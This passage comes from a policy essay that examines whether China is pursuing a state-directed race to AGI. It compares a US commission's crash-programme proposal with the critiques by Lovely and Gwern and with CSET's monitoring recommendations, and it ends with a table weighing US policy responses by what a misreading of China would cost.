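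He also found mistakes. The commission defined AGI as being as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, and also as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two different standards, and a crash programme needs to know when it has finished. His other examples, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", show careless editing but have no bearing on China's intentions. (Lovely made a slip of his own, giving the whole report 344 endnotes when the technology chapter alone has more than 600.)

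Lovely's own evidence about China is fairly thin. He relies largely on the 2017 plan, which set a target of a 1-trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030. He considers that target close to ordinary market forecasts, but it predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what Chinese leaders wanted afterward. He also cites Xi's calls for cooperation and a July 2024 Party document on AI safety, but warns that leaders have reason to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

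Two commissioners gave the strongest reply in an interview with Axios, after DeepSeek's success surprised Washington. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the project, said he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. Randall Schriver, the vice-chair, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation. On this view, the commission did not need proof that China was racing to build AGI, because even a small chance of losing such a race could justify a large effort.

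This is a serious argument, but it does not support Helberg's statement, which was about what China is doing now. The same caution should apply to the American project. If it might provoke a Chinese one, that risk has to count against it.

Lovely reprinted in full a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which mostly supports Lovely's argument. Gwern summarises what the physicist Steve Hsu reported after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project but did find a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any important advance. He also reported that nobody wanted to risk a billion dollars on training one model without clear support from the top. This is a second-hand account of one man's conversations, but it carries some weight because Hsu has long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's.

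Hsu also thinks Chinese science is extremely good at following up once it has a clear target and government orders. If so, sceptics can't assume from the lack of a programme in 2024 that China won't start one later, and an American success could supply the target.

Gwern then asks what the United States would do after winning. If it built AGI a year or two before China, other countries would learn that AGI was possible and rush to build their own. Washington could sabotage their programmes, license the technology to China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the others caught up. Gwern sees no sign that the advocates of a race have chosen among these options. Kuiken told Axios that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. Many people would agree, but this preference doesn't settle what Washington should do with its lead.

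### What the CSET authors recommend

Hannas and his co-authors ask for much less. In 2023 CSET recommended that the federal government, universities and policy institutes work together to support a professional staff that would monitor foreign science from public sources. Hannas and his co-authors had done much of their own search by hand and didn't think they could keep it up without automation and a permanent sponsor. They have since called for public funding of routes to AGI other than LLMs.

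They also welcomed contact with Chinese scientists working on advanced AI, including on safety, and noted that most of these scientists have worked abroad or will. But they wanted such links "captured, characterized, prioritized" as well as encouraged. This monitoring could hinder outreach, because Chinese scientists might be less willing to talk if they knew an American body was recording foreign contacts.

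They considered an unrestrained race risky, but they also saw risks in restrictions that only one country adopts and in agreements that nobody can verify.

The monitoring body would give analysts like Hannas and Chang more money and influence. That is a good reason for other China specialists to check these analysts' many judgement calls, because even honest people can consistently favour their own interests in small decisions.

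But the analysts' interest in more monitoring does not make their claims wrong. Most experts recommend more of what they know how to do, and the papers on spiking networks exist regardless of who counts them. The case for monitoring also does not depend on the claim about China's strategy, because if nobody knows whether Beijing is directing a push for AGI, it is worth paying to find out.

### The missile gap and DeepSeek

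In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, but the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens, according to Obsolete. The supposed gap helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and served to justify a large military build-up.

Lovely uses the episode to warn about hawks who exaggerate. CSET cited it in 2023 to warn about secrecy, arguing that if a country restricts access to its scientific journals, its rivals may form false assumptions and turn to spying, which drives the research further underground.

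Reading too much into China's intentions could start a race in a similar way. American analysts might mistake city plans for national policy and persuade Congress to fund a crash programme. Chinese leaders who had thought AGI could wait might then conclude that Washington considers it decisive and gather their scattered chips in one place, which the analysts would take as proof that they had been right.

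A false alarm about Chinese AGI would do far more harm under some of the measures being discussed than if the US government responded with research grants. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that the government run a simulation to work out when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. He also wants it to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

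The opposite danger is underestimating Chinese laboratories. The commission published its estimates of a one- or two-year lag barely two months before DeepSeek released R1. Chinese laboratories have also produced new designs. Chan told Congress that DeepSeek had found a way to reduce the computing power and memory that a model needs, and that Z.ai and others then adopted it. A government that thought China could only copy would miss much of what it could learn from such work and rely too heavily on its chip controls.

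But the surprise came from DeepSeek, a company that builds LLMs, the approach everybody was already watching. Somebody who spent 2024 looking for brain-inspired AI in Wuhan would have missed it too. DeepSeek's success is a good argument for watching Chinese AI broadly, but it gives no special reason to expect the next surprise from brain research.

Noticing late might also do less harm than the commissioners fear. Stokes argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. He recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. That would reveal a rush to build data centres, while CSET's method is better suited to detecting cheap research that needs few chips.

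Stokes also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, in which case each government would have to guess how far the other had got. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces a set of papers on whether this period of uncertainty is more dangerous than the race itself. Direct talks might make those guesses more accurate. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

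The cost of a misreading depends on the policy that follows from it:

| US response | If China is not racing to AGI | If China is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | No extra cost | Late warning, and little to fall back on if LLMs stall |
| Monitor Chinese science | A modest budget, with useful findings in other fields | Earlier warning |
| Fund other routes to AGI | Some wasted grants, though others may help medicine or robotics | Insurance if LLMs stall |
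| Talk to Beijing | Little cost | A chance to limit the race, if each side can check on the other |
| Launch a crash programme | Great expense, and perhaps the start of a race | Possibly a longer lead, with no agreed plan for using it |

A crash programme might not change the pace much, because four American technology companies have already announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Monitoring, research grants and talks are worth considering even if the claim about China's strategy is probably false. A crash programme needs much stronger evidence, because it could do great harm if China is not racing.
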